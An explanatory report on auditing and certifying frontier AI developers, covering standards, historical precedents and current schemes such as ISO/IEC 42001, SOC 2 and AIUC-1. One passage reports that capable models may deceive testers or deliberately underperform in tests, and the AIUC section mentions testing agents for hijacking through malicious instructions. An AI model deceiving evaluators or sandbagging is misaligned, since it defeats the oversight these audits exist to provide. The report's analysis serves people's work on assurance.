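# Certification and audit standards for advanced AI models

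## What does it mean to audit or certify an AI model or its developer?

An audit is an independent examination of claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. A certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. Both are routine in finance, food production and electrical goods. In the last few years, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed auditing and certifying the most capable AI models and the companies that train them, called frontier developers. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, though laws set their own thresholds.

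The vocabulary of auditing and certification is older than AI, and people in the field use it loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of American bills and pledges, uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model or system. These are different tasks, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what a given law or certificate provides.

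### From the standard to the buyer

Auditing and certification start with a standard, a document in which a recognised body sets out rules or specifications. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) separates standards for a product from standards for how people carry out the work. A product standard for electrical wire might fix the thickness of the insulation, while a process standard might require the factory to keep a record of every batch. Audit criteria are the written benchmarks against which an auditor judges the evidence.

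Someone then has to gather the evidence. For AI, much of it comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation might measure how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but judging the result requires a criterion for how high a rate is too high. An audit compares the evidence with such criteria, and it can draw on documents and staff interviews as well as test results. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary maintained by two international standards bodies, defines an audit as a process for obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. A note to the definition adds that the requirements are set before the audit, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. This condition is hard to meet for AI because many areas of safety have no agreed requirements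 yet.

If the evidence satisfies the criteria, a certifying body can issue a statement of conformity. It may have done the audit itself or relied on another firm's work. Accreditation is an authoritative body's attestation that the certifier or auditor is competent, impartial and consistent. According to *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the International Accreditation Forum, accreditation is voluntary in most countries, though many certifiers seek it. A buyer, insurer or regulator then acts on the certificate without repeating the work. The certificate gives them only an assurance. ISO/IEC states that a statement of conformity does not of itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee, so any legal force has to come from a contract or a statute.

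Electrical product testing shows how the links fit together. Before the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, where miles of untried wiring ran close to walls of jute and plaster. They brought in an electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the installations, and then wrote the policies. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, describes how Merrill later opened a testing laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station, with money from insurers and some manufacturers. He had $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, and ran his first test on 24 March 1894. The product was an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof, but concluded that asbestos absorbed moisture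 and was not an insulator.

By 1906 the laboratory had a label to award, and it developed a certification procedure over the following years. A manufacturer applied, described the device and sent in samples. Engineers tested the samples, often until they failed. In 1916 testing took a month on average. A council of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, reviewed the findings and could approve or reject them. About half of the products passed, and manufacturers paid whether or not theirs did. If a product passed, an inspector went to the factory with a handbook written for that product, checked the first lot and returned regularly afterwards. The laboratory also re-tested appliances at least once a year. An insurer who saw the label could write a policy on a building without examining the inside of its switches.

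Underwriters Laboratories wrote many of the standards, did the testing and issued the label. The authorised history mentions no accreditor above it, but the expert councils and the insurers, who stood to lose money on a bad label, each did part of an accreditor's job. In 1917 the laboratory separated its finances from the insurers' national board and came to depend on manufacturers' fees.

Both accounts of these years come from the organisation itself, so their praise for its rigour deserves some scepticism. The authorised history does admit that fire-safety experts, including the laboratory's own, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The material later proved deadly to people who inhaled it, though the history also credits it with saving many lives from fire. The engineers had correctly measured the fire risk that worried insurers, but nobody was testing for lung disease.

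"Third party" has more than one meaning in auditing. ISO/IEC defines a third party as a checker who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. An auditor whom the developer hires and pays can meet that definition. Groves and colleagues call that auditor second-party, and reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company under examination. ISO/IEC uses "second-party" for a customer who checks its own supplier. When a company announces a third-party audit, it is therefore worth checking whether the company hired the auditor.

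### Why publication does not close the gap

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) treats information asymmetry as the main problem that certification exists to solve. The fire insurers of 1893 faced this problem because they could not tell good wiring from bad by looking at it. A buyer must pick a good supplier and then check that the supplier keeps to the agreement, and both are hard when the supplier knows far more about the product. Some properties of an AI system, such as bias or resistance to rare attacks, show up only after many observations, so an organised tester can find them where a single customer cannot. Outsiders cannot observe other properties, such as whether the developer tested its model thoroughly before release. Cihon and colleagues call these "Potemkin attributes", and verifying them requires inside information.

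Brundage and colleagues say that companies could and should publish more, but that publication will cover less and less of what matters. A developer may use its riskiest systems only internally, or give them only to selected customers, so tests of the public product miss them. Publishing some details would help attackers, which is why companies already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats. As systems grow more complex, their final outputs reveal less about how they work. More capable models may also deceive their testers or deliberately perform badly in a test.

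Readers of a company's own safety report also cannot tell what the company left out. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, often omit the methods behind outside evaluations and sometimes do not name the evaluator. An audit addresses this by letting an outsider see the confidential material and publish only the conclusion. This is a good argument for audits, but it comes from advocates, and some of Brundage's co-authors work for firms with a commercial interest in assurance, such as UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company.

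The gap also exists within companies. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may know little about whether the people in charge of safety are doing what the company promised. The board can learn as much from an outside report as the public can.

Giving auditors access to a developer's secrets increases the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They respond to this concern by noting that banks and cloud providers, which also have a great deal to lose, routinely submit to outside security reviews. This shows that confidential review is workable in general, but it remains unclear how much access a frontier developer can safely give.

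### Four things a certificate can cover

A certificate in AI can cover a model, a deployed system, an organisation's management process or an auditor. The model is the trained network. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, describes a deployed system as the model integrated into a particular application with its user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can be used in many systems with quite different risks. The management process is the way an organisation assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects its own mistakes. An individual auditor can earn a certificate through training and examinations, while the equivalent for an auditing firm is accreditation.

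Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is certified to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. If a hospital is considering a patient-advice service that another firm has built on Claude, it can learn from the certificate that an outside body found Anthropic's management of information security to meet the standard. This is useful, but the certifier did not examine whether the model gives dangerous advice about doses. It also did not examine the other firm's software, which may feed the model incomplete patient records or lack a filter that Anthropic uses in its own products. To judge how far to trust the certifier, the hospital would have to look up the certifier's accreditation.

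Likewise, a good test result for a model does not show that its developer is secure. A model could pass every medical test on the day of the examination while its developer left the trained weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, open to theft. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole organisation from one component an "abstraction error". Certificates make this mistake easy because companies rarely state a certificate's scope beside the logo on their website.

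When Cihon and colleagues surveyed AI certification in 2021, they found programmes for systems, individuals and organisations, but none for management processes. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, now covers these. Cihon and colleagues also recommended that certifiers emphasise lasting governance criteria, because technical criteria go out of date as AI changes. The trade-off is that a process certificate can outlast several generations of models largely because it certifies so little about any one of them.

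The frontier AI field has no settled way to vouch for its auditors. In a 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, observed that the new Illinois law on AI audits requires competence and financial independence but creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board. They would gain from a formal auditing profession, but they are specific about what the law lacks.

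### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Most proposals would have an auditor start from the developer's safety framework, a published account of how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. A framework typically names dangerous levels of capability, the tests that would detect them and the safeguards the company would then apply. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with a framework in May 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that California now requires large frontier developers to publish one, and that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply one to its AI Office.

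An auditor can ask two quite separate questions about such a document. A compliance audit asks whether the developer did what its framework, or the law, says. An adequacy assessment asks whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low even if the developer followed it to the letter. (Homewood and colleagues prefer "compliance review" for the voluntary kind, since "audit" usually implies a more formal process and more confidence in the result.)

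A framework might commit a company to test each new model for help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards before release if the score exceeds 60. The compliance auditor uses the company's records to check that the test took place before the release, what the score was and whether the safeguards were in place. The adequacy assessor asks why the threshold is 60, whether the test would catch a model that is more capable than it appears, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. A company whose model scores 59 passes the compliance audit with no safeguards, but it may still have released something dangerous. A company with a very cautious framework can fail the compliance audit by breaking one of its own rules, even if it does little harm.

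Cihon and colleagues name two ways a certificate can mislead. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the holder does not meet the criteria. In "means-ends decoupling", the holder meets the criteria, but they do not achieve the scheme's purpose. A compliance audit can guard against only the first.

Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy because the company has already written the criteria, however vaguely. Judging adequacy requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the frameworks seldom help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that they typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, and tend to cover only some kinds of risk. It also found no standardised external audits of compliance. Developers have so far been more comfortable with narrower exercises. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry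 body, described how its member firms use outside assessments of their safety claims, but its report expressly excluded broader AI auditing and checks of regulatory compliance. The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, will go further, but on the Malackowskis' reading they will still check only whether the company followed its safety plan.

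## Does certification make safety practice routine?

A compliance audit checks whether a company kept its promises. Supporters of certification also hope that expecting the next audit will change how people work between audits, until safety work becomes routine. The idea comes from management standards such as ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for environmental protection, which let a company set most of its own targets but prescribe how it must pursue them. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes what ISO 14001 requires of a factory: a full review of its environmental practices, a plan of action, assigned responsibilities, and a way of correcting problems.

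### How a rule becomes a habit

Suppose a frontier developer applies this method to dangerous-capability testing. It has promised to check before each release whether a model could, for instance, carry out a serious cyberattack. Without a routine, the tests depend on a few people who remember to run them and have enough influence to delay a launch.

The company starts with a written procedure. It lists which models need the tests (including updates to old models, and models that only staff will use), how much time and computing power the testers get, and what score requires extra safeguards. It also names one person who is responsible for the procedure and must sign off before any model is released. For every test, the company records the exact version of the model, the date, the settings, the result and any departure from the procedure.

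Some months later the internal auditors, employees who do not report to the testing team, check each release for a matching test record. Eight of the nine releases have one. For the ninth, the testers had examined a version from two weeks before the launch, and engineers had trained the model further after that. The auditors log a failure even though nobody meant to evade the rule, and the company has to test the version it released and find out how the gap arose. It discovers that the release software never checked which version the testers had seen. Engineers change the software so that it blocks any model without a signed record for that exact version.

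Certification exists to bring about this last change, the block on untested releases. Proper testing used to depend on someone remembering to do it, but now skipping the test takes deliberate effort. When the outside auditor returns, she draws her own sample of releases, looks for any that went out untested, and checks that nobody has switched the block off. The certificate expires unless she is satisfied, so the company has a reason to keep the block even after everyone has forgotten why it was added.

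The process can go wrong at any of these steps. Staff may learn to fill in the record afterwards, or the owner may have a title but no power. Companies have a particular reason to avoid logging failures, because a written admission can be used against them. Potoski and Prakash noted that regulators may punish violations that a firm uncovers in its own audit, and that about 25 American states had passed laws to protect firms that disclosed and corrected them. Those laws made no detectable difference to whether a plant sought ISO 14001. Plants in the states that had them spent about six percentage points more of their time in breach of air-pollution rules, though poor compliance may have prompted the laws rather than resulted from them. An auditor should be suspicious if an AI developer's log contains very few failures, because the company's lawyers may be discouraging written criticism.

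A routine also preserves whatever the company puts into it, including weak tests. If the cyberattack test is too easy to fool, a company that follows the procedure will still run that test before every release.

### Who asks for the certificate

Potoski and Prakash put the initial price of an ISO 14001 system and its audit at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told them that large sites spent about $1 million. A frontier developer could easily afford this. Delayed launches and outsiders reading its internal messages would concern it more, so somebody has to make the certificate valuable enough to justify them.

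Business customers are the most obvious candidates to demand certification. Ford required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001, and the British government makes Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, a condition of some contracts. Consumers seem to matter less. Of the three plant managers whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed, only one thought the certificate meant anything to consumers. Investors also have an interest in certification, since a serious accident or a stolen model could destroy much of the value of their shares, and they cannot see that risk in the accounts. The AI assurance professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed expected regulation and market forces to decide whether their field grows.

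Insurers can go further than most customers. They can require a certificate before they write a policy, charge certified companies less, or refuse to cover AI losses at all. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, has tied its insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1. But insurers price risk from past losses, and frontier AI has produced few of the losses that matter most here. Insurers also have no financial stake in damage above a policy's limit. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the damage would far exceed what any insurer had agreed to pay, and the premium would not reflect the excess. The fire insurers' laboratory similarly overlooked the harm from asbestos.

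Some insurers would rather leave AI out of their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An exclusion gives a company more reason to avoid accidents, because it must pay for them itself, but the insurer then loses its financial reason to inspect the company.

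Courts create demand more slowly. If a person harmed by a model sues for negligence, an American court will ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done. A recognised standard is evidence of that, even against a company that never sought certification. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug owners had not fitted radios either, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry may be less careful than it should be. A certificate would therefore help an AI developer's defence but would not guarantee that it succeeds.

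These pressures all reward companies for holding a certificate, whether or not they follow the practices it certifies. A website's seal, for example, could raise sales or prices even if it were inaccurate. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, pointed out that a website can show a seal to some visitors and hide it from others to measure whether it raises sales. He also cited research that found online merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

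### Are certified firms better, or do better firms get certified?

If certified firms have fewer accidents than others, certification may have made them safer, or firms that were already careful may be the ones that apply. Researchers call the second explanation selection. If selection explains the difference, buyers can still use the certificate to find careful suppliers, but certification does almost nothing to make AI developers safer.

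If researchers certified a randomly chosen half of the applicants, they could attribute any later difference between the halves to certification. The main studies of these standards had no random assignment, so they rely on statistical substitutes for it.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched California companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not, and followed both groups, nearly 1,000 companies in all. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the cost of injuries did not.

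Matching can balance only the traits that researchers can observe. Two machine shops of the same size in the same trade may differ in how competent the owner is, and a competent owner is more likely both to seek ISO 9001 and to stay in business. A firm that expects to close next year is also unlikely to spend money on a certificate. Selection of this kind may explain much of the large gap in survival. The safety result is more relevant here, and it is small. ISO 9001 is a standard for consistent quality, so a large effect on injuries would be surprising, and a certificate for good management in general is weak evidence of safety.

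Potoski and Prakash studied whether a management certificate makes a company obey the rules, which is closer to the question about AI. Their sample was 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of which held ISO 14001 certification by December 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance. They then estimated two equations. The first used each facility's size, emissions, past violations, inspections and surroundings to predict whether it would get certified. The second estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for the factors that had led facilities to get certified.

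Certified plants spent an estimated eight percentage points less time out of compliance, or nearly four weeks a year. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about one point to about 14. The raw averages were much closer, with certified plants out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%.

Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical correction. The correction is more credible because the plants with the best records were not the most likely to join. Plants that had been out of compliance for about half of 1995 and 1996 were almost twice as likely to join as those with perfect or very poor records, and frequently inspected plants were also more likely to join. If plants with problems seek the certificate, a simple comparison will understate its benefit. The estimated gain was indeed smaller among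 plants with perfect records.

The correction still depends on assumptions, including that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defended this assumption by arguing that American rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting and do not cap the amount a plant emits, and they said that their results did not depend on it. The study's timing is another weakness, since a plant certified late in 2001 had built up most of its measured record before then. They also had no data on other voluntary programmes that a plant might have joined. The study is decent evidence that certification improved compliance somewhat, but it does not support a much stronger conclusion.

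It provides less evidence about why. To keep its ISO 14001 certificate, a plant must maintain the management system and a commitment to improve, but it does not have to show better compliance. Potoski and Prakash conjectured that the system dealt with violations that came from ignorance, while the outside audit deterred deliberate shirking. Regulators and managers repeatedly mentioned the deterrent in interviews. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also required a management system, but it did not appear to reduce its members' pollution in an earlier study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox. The study's title, *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, suggests that they blamed the lack of sanctions. The comparison is rough, because King and Lenox measured emissions, while Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the law.

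Website seals give the clearest case of certification that selected the wrong firms. In the early 2000s TRUSTe was the best-known American organisation that certified websites' privacy practices, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. Edelman set out what such a seal must do to be informative. Let P(t) be the chance that a site is trustworthy before a visitor sees the seal. By Bayes' rule, the chance after seeing it is

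P(t | seal) = P(seal | t) × P(t) / P(seal).

P(t | seal), the probability that a site with the seal is trustworthy, is higher than P(t) only if P(seal | t) is greater than P(seal), the share of all sites that carry the seal. This happens only if trustworthy sites carry the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do.

He tested this on about half a million of the most popular websites. He judged their trustworthiness using SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up for email at each site to count the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's programs on a virtual computer to look for spyware. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites carried TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Certified sites were slightly less likely to be trustworthy than uncertified ones (94.6% compared with 97.5%).

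When Edelman repeated the analysis on only sites with forms or downloads, the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. This addresses the objection that certified sites tend to be more complicated and so have more ways to fail an automated test. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed, on average, and that every certified site had to change something before it received the seal.

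Both accounts can be true. TRUSTe's requirements dealt mainly with privacy policies and placed no limit on how much email a site sent or what its software did to a visitor's computer. A site could correct its policy, earn the seal and go on installing spyware. SiteAdvisor measured what visitors cared about, so part of the gap reflects TRUSTe's narrower criteria. (Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) He also found signs that TRUSTe enforced its own rules weakly. TRUSTe, whose income came from the sites it certified, had revoked two certificates in ten years and had concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

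The developer's routine above depends heavily on the repeat visit, which often did not happen. The FTC (2015), the American consumer-protection regulator, approved a final order against TRUSTe after alleging that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013, while its website told the public that these checks took place every year. In 1999 the FTC had endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

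Edelman contrasted TRUSTe with BBBOnLine, a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. This is encouraging, but three sites are too few to support a firm conclusion. The advantage was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimated advantage was negative, though also not significant. BBBOnLine was also slow, built up a backlog and eventually closed to new applicants.

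### A factory in Karachi and a law in New York

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. A few weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA relied on an inspection by a local contractor. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. A competent inspection should still have noticed that workers could not get out, even though it could not be expected to prevent arson.

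The case is troubling because the formal arrangements were all in place. The published standard had relevant criteria, the inspection was done by outsiders, and the certifier was an established international firm accredited for this work. Anyone who worked in the building could have pointed out the hazard. A foreign clothing buyer who looked at the paperwork could not have told this certificate from a sound one.

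New York City's Local Law 144 failed less visibly. Since July 2023 it has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

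The other employers may not have broken the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have concluded that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this ambiguity. An employer that received an unflattering audit also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool.

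The city relied largely on complaints to find violations, although rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved in the decision. When the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025, the city's consumer department had received two complaints in about two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

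### What carries over to AI developers

The Karachi inspection and the ISO 14001 audits differed more in the government oversight behind them than in their paperwork. Government inspectors visited the American plants and recorded their violations whether or not a plant was certified. Potoski and Prakash cautioned that ISO 14001 might not work if mandatory regulation were weaker. Their result therefore applies best to promises that an AI developer is also legally required to keep and that a regulator can check independently. TRUSTe is the closer precedent where the certificate is the only check.

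New York's difficulty over who is covered should be smaller for frontier AI, because the leading developers are well known. But a similar difficulty could easily arise over which releases are covered. If a procedure requires tests for each "major" release and the developer decides what counts as major, it could release a series of minor updates untested without breaking the rules. Complaints will not reveal this, because the public cannot see that a test did not take place. The auditor needs a complete list of models in use, taken from the company's own systems, and should choose which ones to examine. Private interviews with engineers would serve the purpose that interviews with the garment workers should have served in Karachi.

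Having few developers makes thorough audits easier but also makes auditors more dependent on each client. BBBOnLine's careful scrutiny was hard to extend to thousands of websites, but auditors could spend months on each of a dozen AI companies. TRUSTe had more than 1,500 certified sites in 2006 and charged at most $7,999 a year, so it could have afforded to lose almost any one of them. An audit firm with three frontier clients would risk a large part of its income every time it refused a certificate. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them report more honestly.

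Annual visits also suit a factory whose equipment changes slowly better than an AI developer that may release several models between visits. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, and that a new release or serious incident trigger a new review. They also worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. More frequent visits would make that more likely if each one only confirmed that the forms were complete.

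Researchers won't be able to repeat the ISO 14001 study on frontier developers because there are too few of them. Potoski and Prakash had 151 certified plants among more than 3,700 and could only just distinguish the effect from zero, so a dozen companies would give no usable estimate. The disasters that matter most are also, one hopes, too rare to serve as a measure of success. Evidence will have to come from inside the companies, including some from the routine itself. An auditor can compare how many releases lacked a matching test record before the scheme began and two years later. She can also check how long the company took to correct each failure, whether its own staff found the problem first, and whether the person who signs off on releases has ever refused to sign and, if so, whether the company then delayed the launch.

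## What can AI companies be certified against today?

Frontier developers already hold several certificates, mostly for how they manage their work or protect customers' data. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international standard for managing AI. SOC 2 reports, which accountants write, cover the security and privacy of online services. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which take actions such as refunding a customer or editing code. Laboratories such as UL Solutions certify physical products, some of which contain AI. None of these schemes sets a limit on how dangerous a frontier model may be.

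### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and it is still in its first edition. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which it builds, supplies or uses AI. Oracle, which holds a certificate, notes that the structure largely follows ISO 27001, the information-security standard, so a company that meets one can reuse much of its paperwork for the other.

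Every certified organisation must have an AI policy, assess its risks and its effects on people and society, audit itself, and correct the failures it finds. An annex adds 38 controls in nine groups. These include data, the system's life cycle, and relationships with suppliers and customers, according to 365agents, a seller of AI voice agents. A company can leave out some controls, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that names the ones it uses and justifies leaving out the rest.

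Before any audit, the company decides which products and activities its management system covers. The certifier can challenge a misleading scope but does not audit anything outside it. IBM holds a certificate for the management system behind its Granite language models. Microsoft obtained one for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, its service for offering AI models to customers. It separately lists a certificate for its office assistant, 365 Copilot.

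The first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the policy, the risk assessments and the statement of applicability, and check that the company is ready for a full audit. In stage two, they check whether people do what the documents describe. An auditor might pick three models and ask for the impact assessment of each. She would then choose one risk from each assessment and trace it to the control that should reduce it and the records that show the control working. She interviews the staff responsible but does not normally test the models herself. If she finds a major failure, the company must correct it before the certifier can issue a certificate. For a minor failure, the certifier can accept a plan to correct it.

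The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the management system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewal. These rules come from an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and apply to all management system certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that work on AI, including what their auditors must know about the technology and how much time an audit needs.

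Certification began before the international rules on AI expertise existed. According to Sensiba, an American accounting firm that audits AI companies, the accreditation body ANAB approved its first ISO 42001 certifier in September 2024. Anthropic (2025) announced the following January that it had been certified by Schellman, whose ANAB accreditation predated those rules.

OpenAI also lists ISO 42001 among its credentials. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives a broad scope, covering its "consumer and business AI products and models", but does not name the certifier or give the dates. Anaplan, a software company that is also certified, says that few others are and names Amazon's cloud business, Snowflake and ServiceNow among them.

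Anthropic's announcement says that the certificate validates, among other things, "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The standard requires Anthropic to have a process for testing and to follow it. It does not require Schellman to test Claude, though the announcement could easily be read that way. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown, whose company BABL AI audits algorithms, gives the example of a firm with excellent governance documents and a hiring model that produces biased results. Brown points out that a management-system audit will not detect the bias. The certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, for which separate European standards are in preparation.

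### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on the controls around a service that a company runs for its customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the company chooses which of the others to include. For a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. They might check that departing employees lost their access promptly, that engineers obtained approval before changing the software, and that staff followed up on security alerts.

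In a SOC 2 report, which is not strictly a certificate, accountants describe their tests and any exceptions they found. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a SOC 2 report that contains failures, and customers have to read the report to find them. The report has no fixed expiry date, but customers usually expect a new one each year.

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers account holders a Type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026 that covers every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Software companies often omit this category, but it comes closest to covering whether ChatGPT's answers are right.

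OpenAI's SOC 2 report applies to its business services. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is a table that lists SOC 2 and two ISO standards for products such as ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding assistant Codex, but it has no column for ISO 42001. Because the table lists products, a customer cannot tell from it whether the same criteria are met by the computers that train OpenAI's next model or by a model that only its own researchers use.

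The criteria also predate the present AI industry. Tevora, a security consultancy, dates them to 2017 and their revised guidance to 2022. The AICPA has drafted an update, open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. For now, accountants examine OpenAI against much the same criteria they use for an online payroll service.

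### AIUC-1 and product schemes

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what an AI system does. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurance start-up, launched it in 2025 and issues certificates for particular agents. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact (Schellman, 2026). AIUC revises it every quarter. One edition has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consultancy service.

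An outside audit firm inspects the agent's code, settings and logs, while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 simulations for ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents. Some tested whether the agent would invent facts, and others tested whether an attacker could hijack it with malicious instructions. Auditors review the company's controls once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every quarter.

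An agent can still change a lot between quarterly tests. Most business agents run on another company's model. If that company replaces the model two weeks after a test, the agent could run on the new one for eleven weeks before AIUC tests it again, unless the change prompts an earlier test.

Most of the companies certified so far are businesses that build agents. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported certificates for Fieldguide's auditing agents in May and for BlackLine, which makes finance software, in November. KPMG's certificate covers a single agent that interviews KPMG staff by voice to collect their expertise. None of these three companies is a frontier developer. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

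AIUC has an unusual number of roles. It wrote the standard, and it accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for the companies that pass. Sensiba became a fully accredited assessor after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service company (Sensiba, 2026). ANAB, by contrast, did not write ISO 42001 and does not issue certificates to AI companies. If AIUC has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss, it has good reason to test strictly. But according to its announcement about ElevenLabs, "leading insurers" offer the policy, so how strong this incentive is depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear.

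The accounting profession has nonetheless given the standard some backing. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA and AIUC had launched a joint certification. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partners call it a review of "business risk", which is fair, since its main audience is companies worried about what an agent might do to them or their customers.

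UL Solutions works on physical products. One standard in this field is UL 4600, which was first published in 2020 and covers autonomous products, especially self-driving vehicles. The manufacturer must supply a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for its stated use. An assessor examines the argument and looks for hazards it misses. UL 4600 sets no maximum accident rate.

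An assessor working from a safety case has to consider whether the product is safe enough, a question an ISO 42001 auditor can largely avoid. But a self-driving lorry has a defined job and a limited set of roads and weather conditions, whereas frontier developers sell models for almost any task, including many they have not thought of. Product certificates also tend to assume that the design stays the same, but frontier models seldom do for long.

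### How much of frontier risk do they cover?

Developers' safety frameworks deal mainly with dangerous capabilities, theft of model weights and loss of control. Some also address models that staff use internally, whether or not those models are later released. The existing schemes cover all of these to some extent.

| Risk | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | The company must consider misuse, but chooses its own tests and limits | Not covered | Tests of one agent with its safeguards on |
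| Theft of model weights | General risk management, with detailed security usually left to ISO 27001 | Access controls, if the weights are part of the examined service | Security of the agent, not of the developer's training systems |
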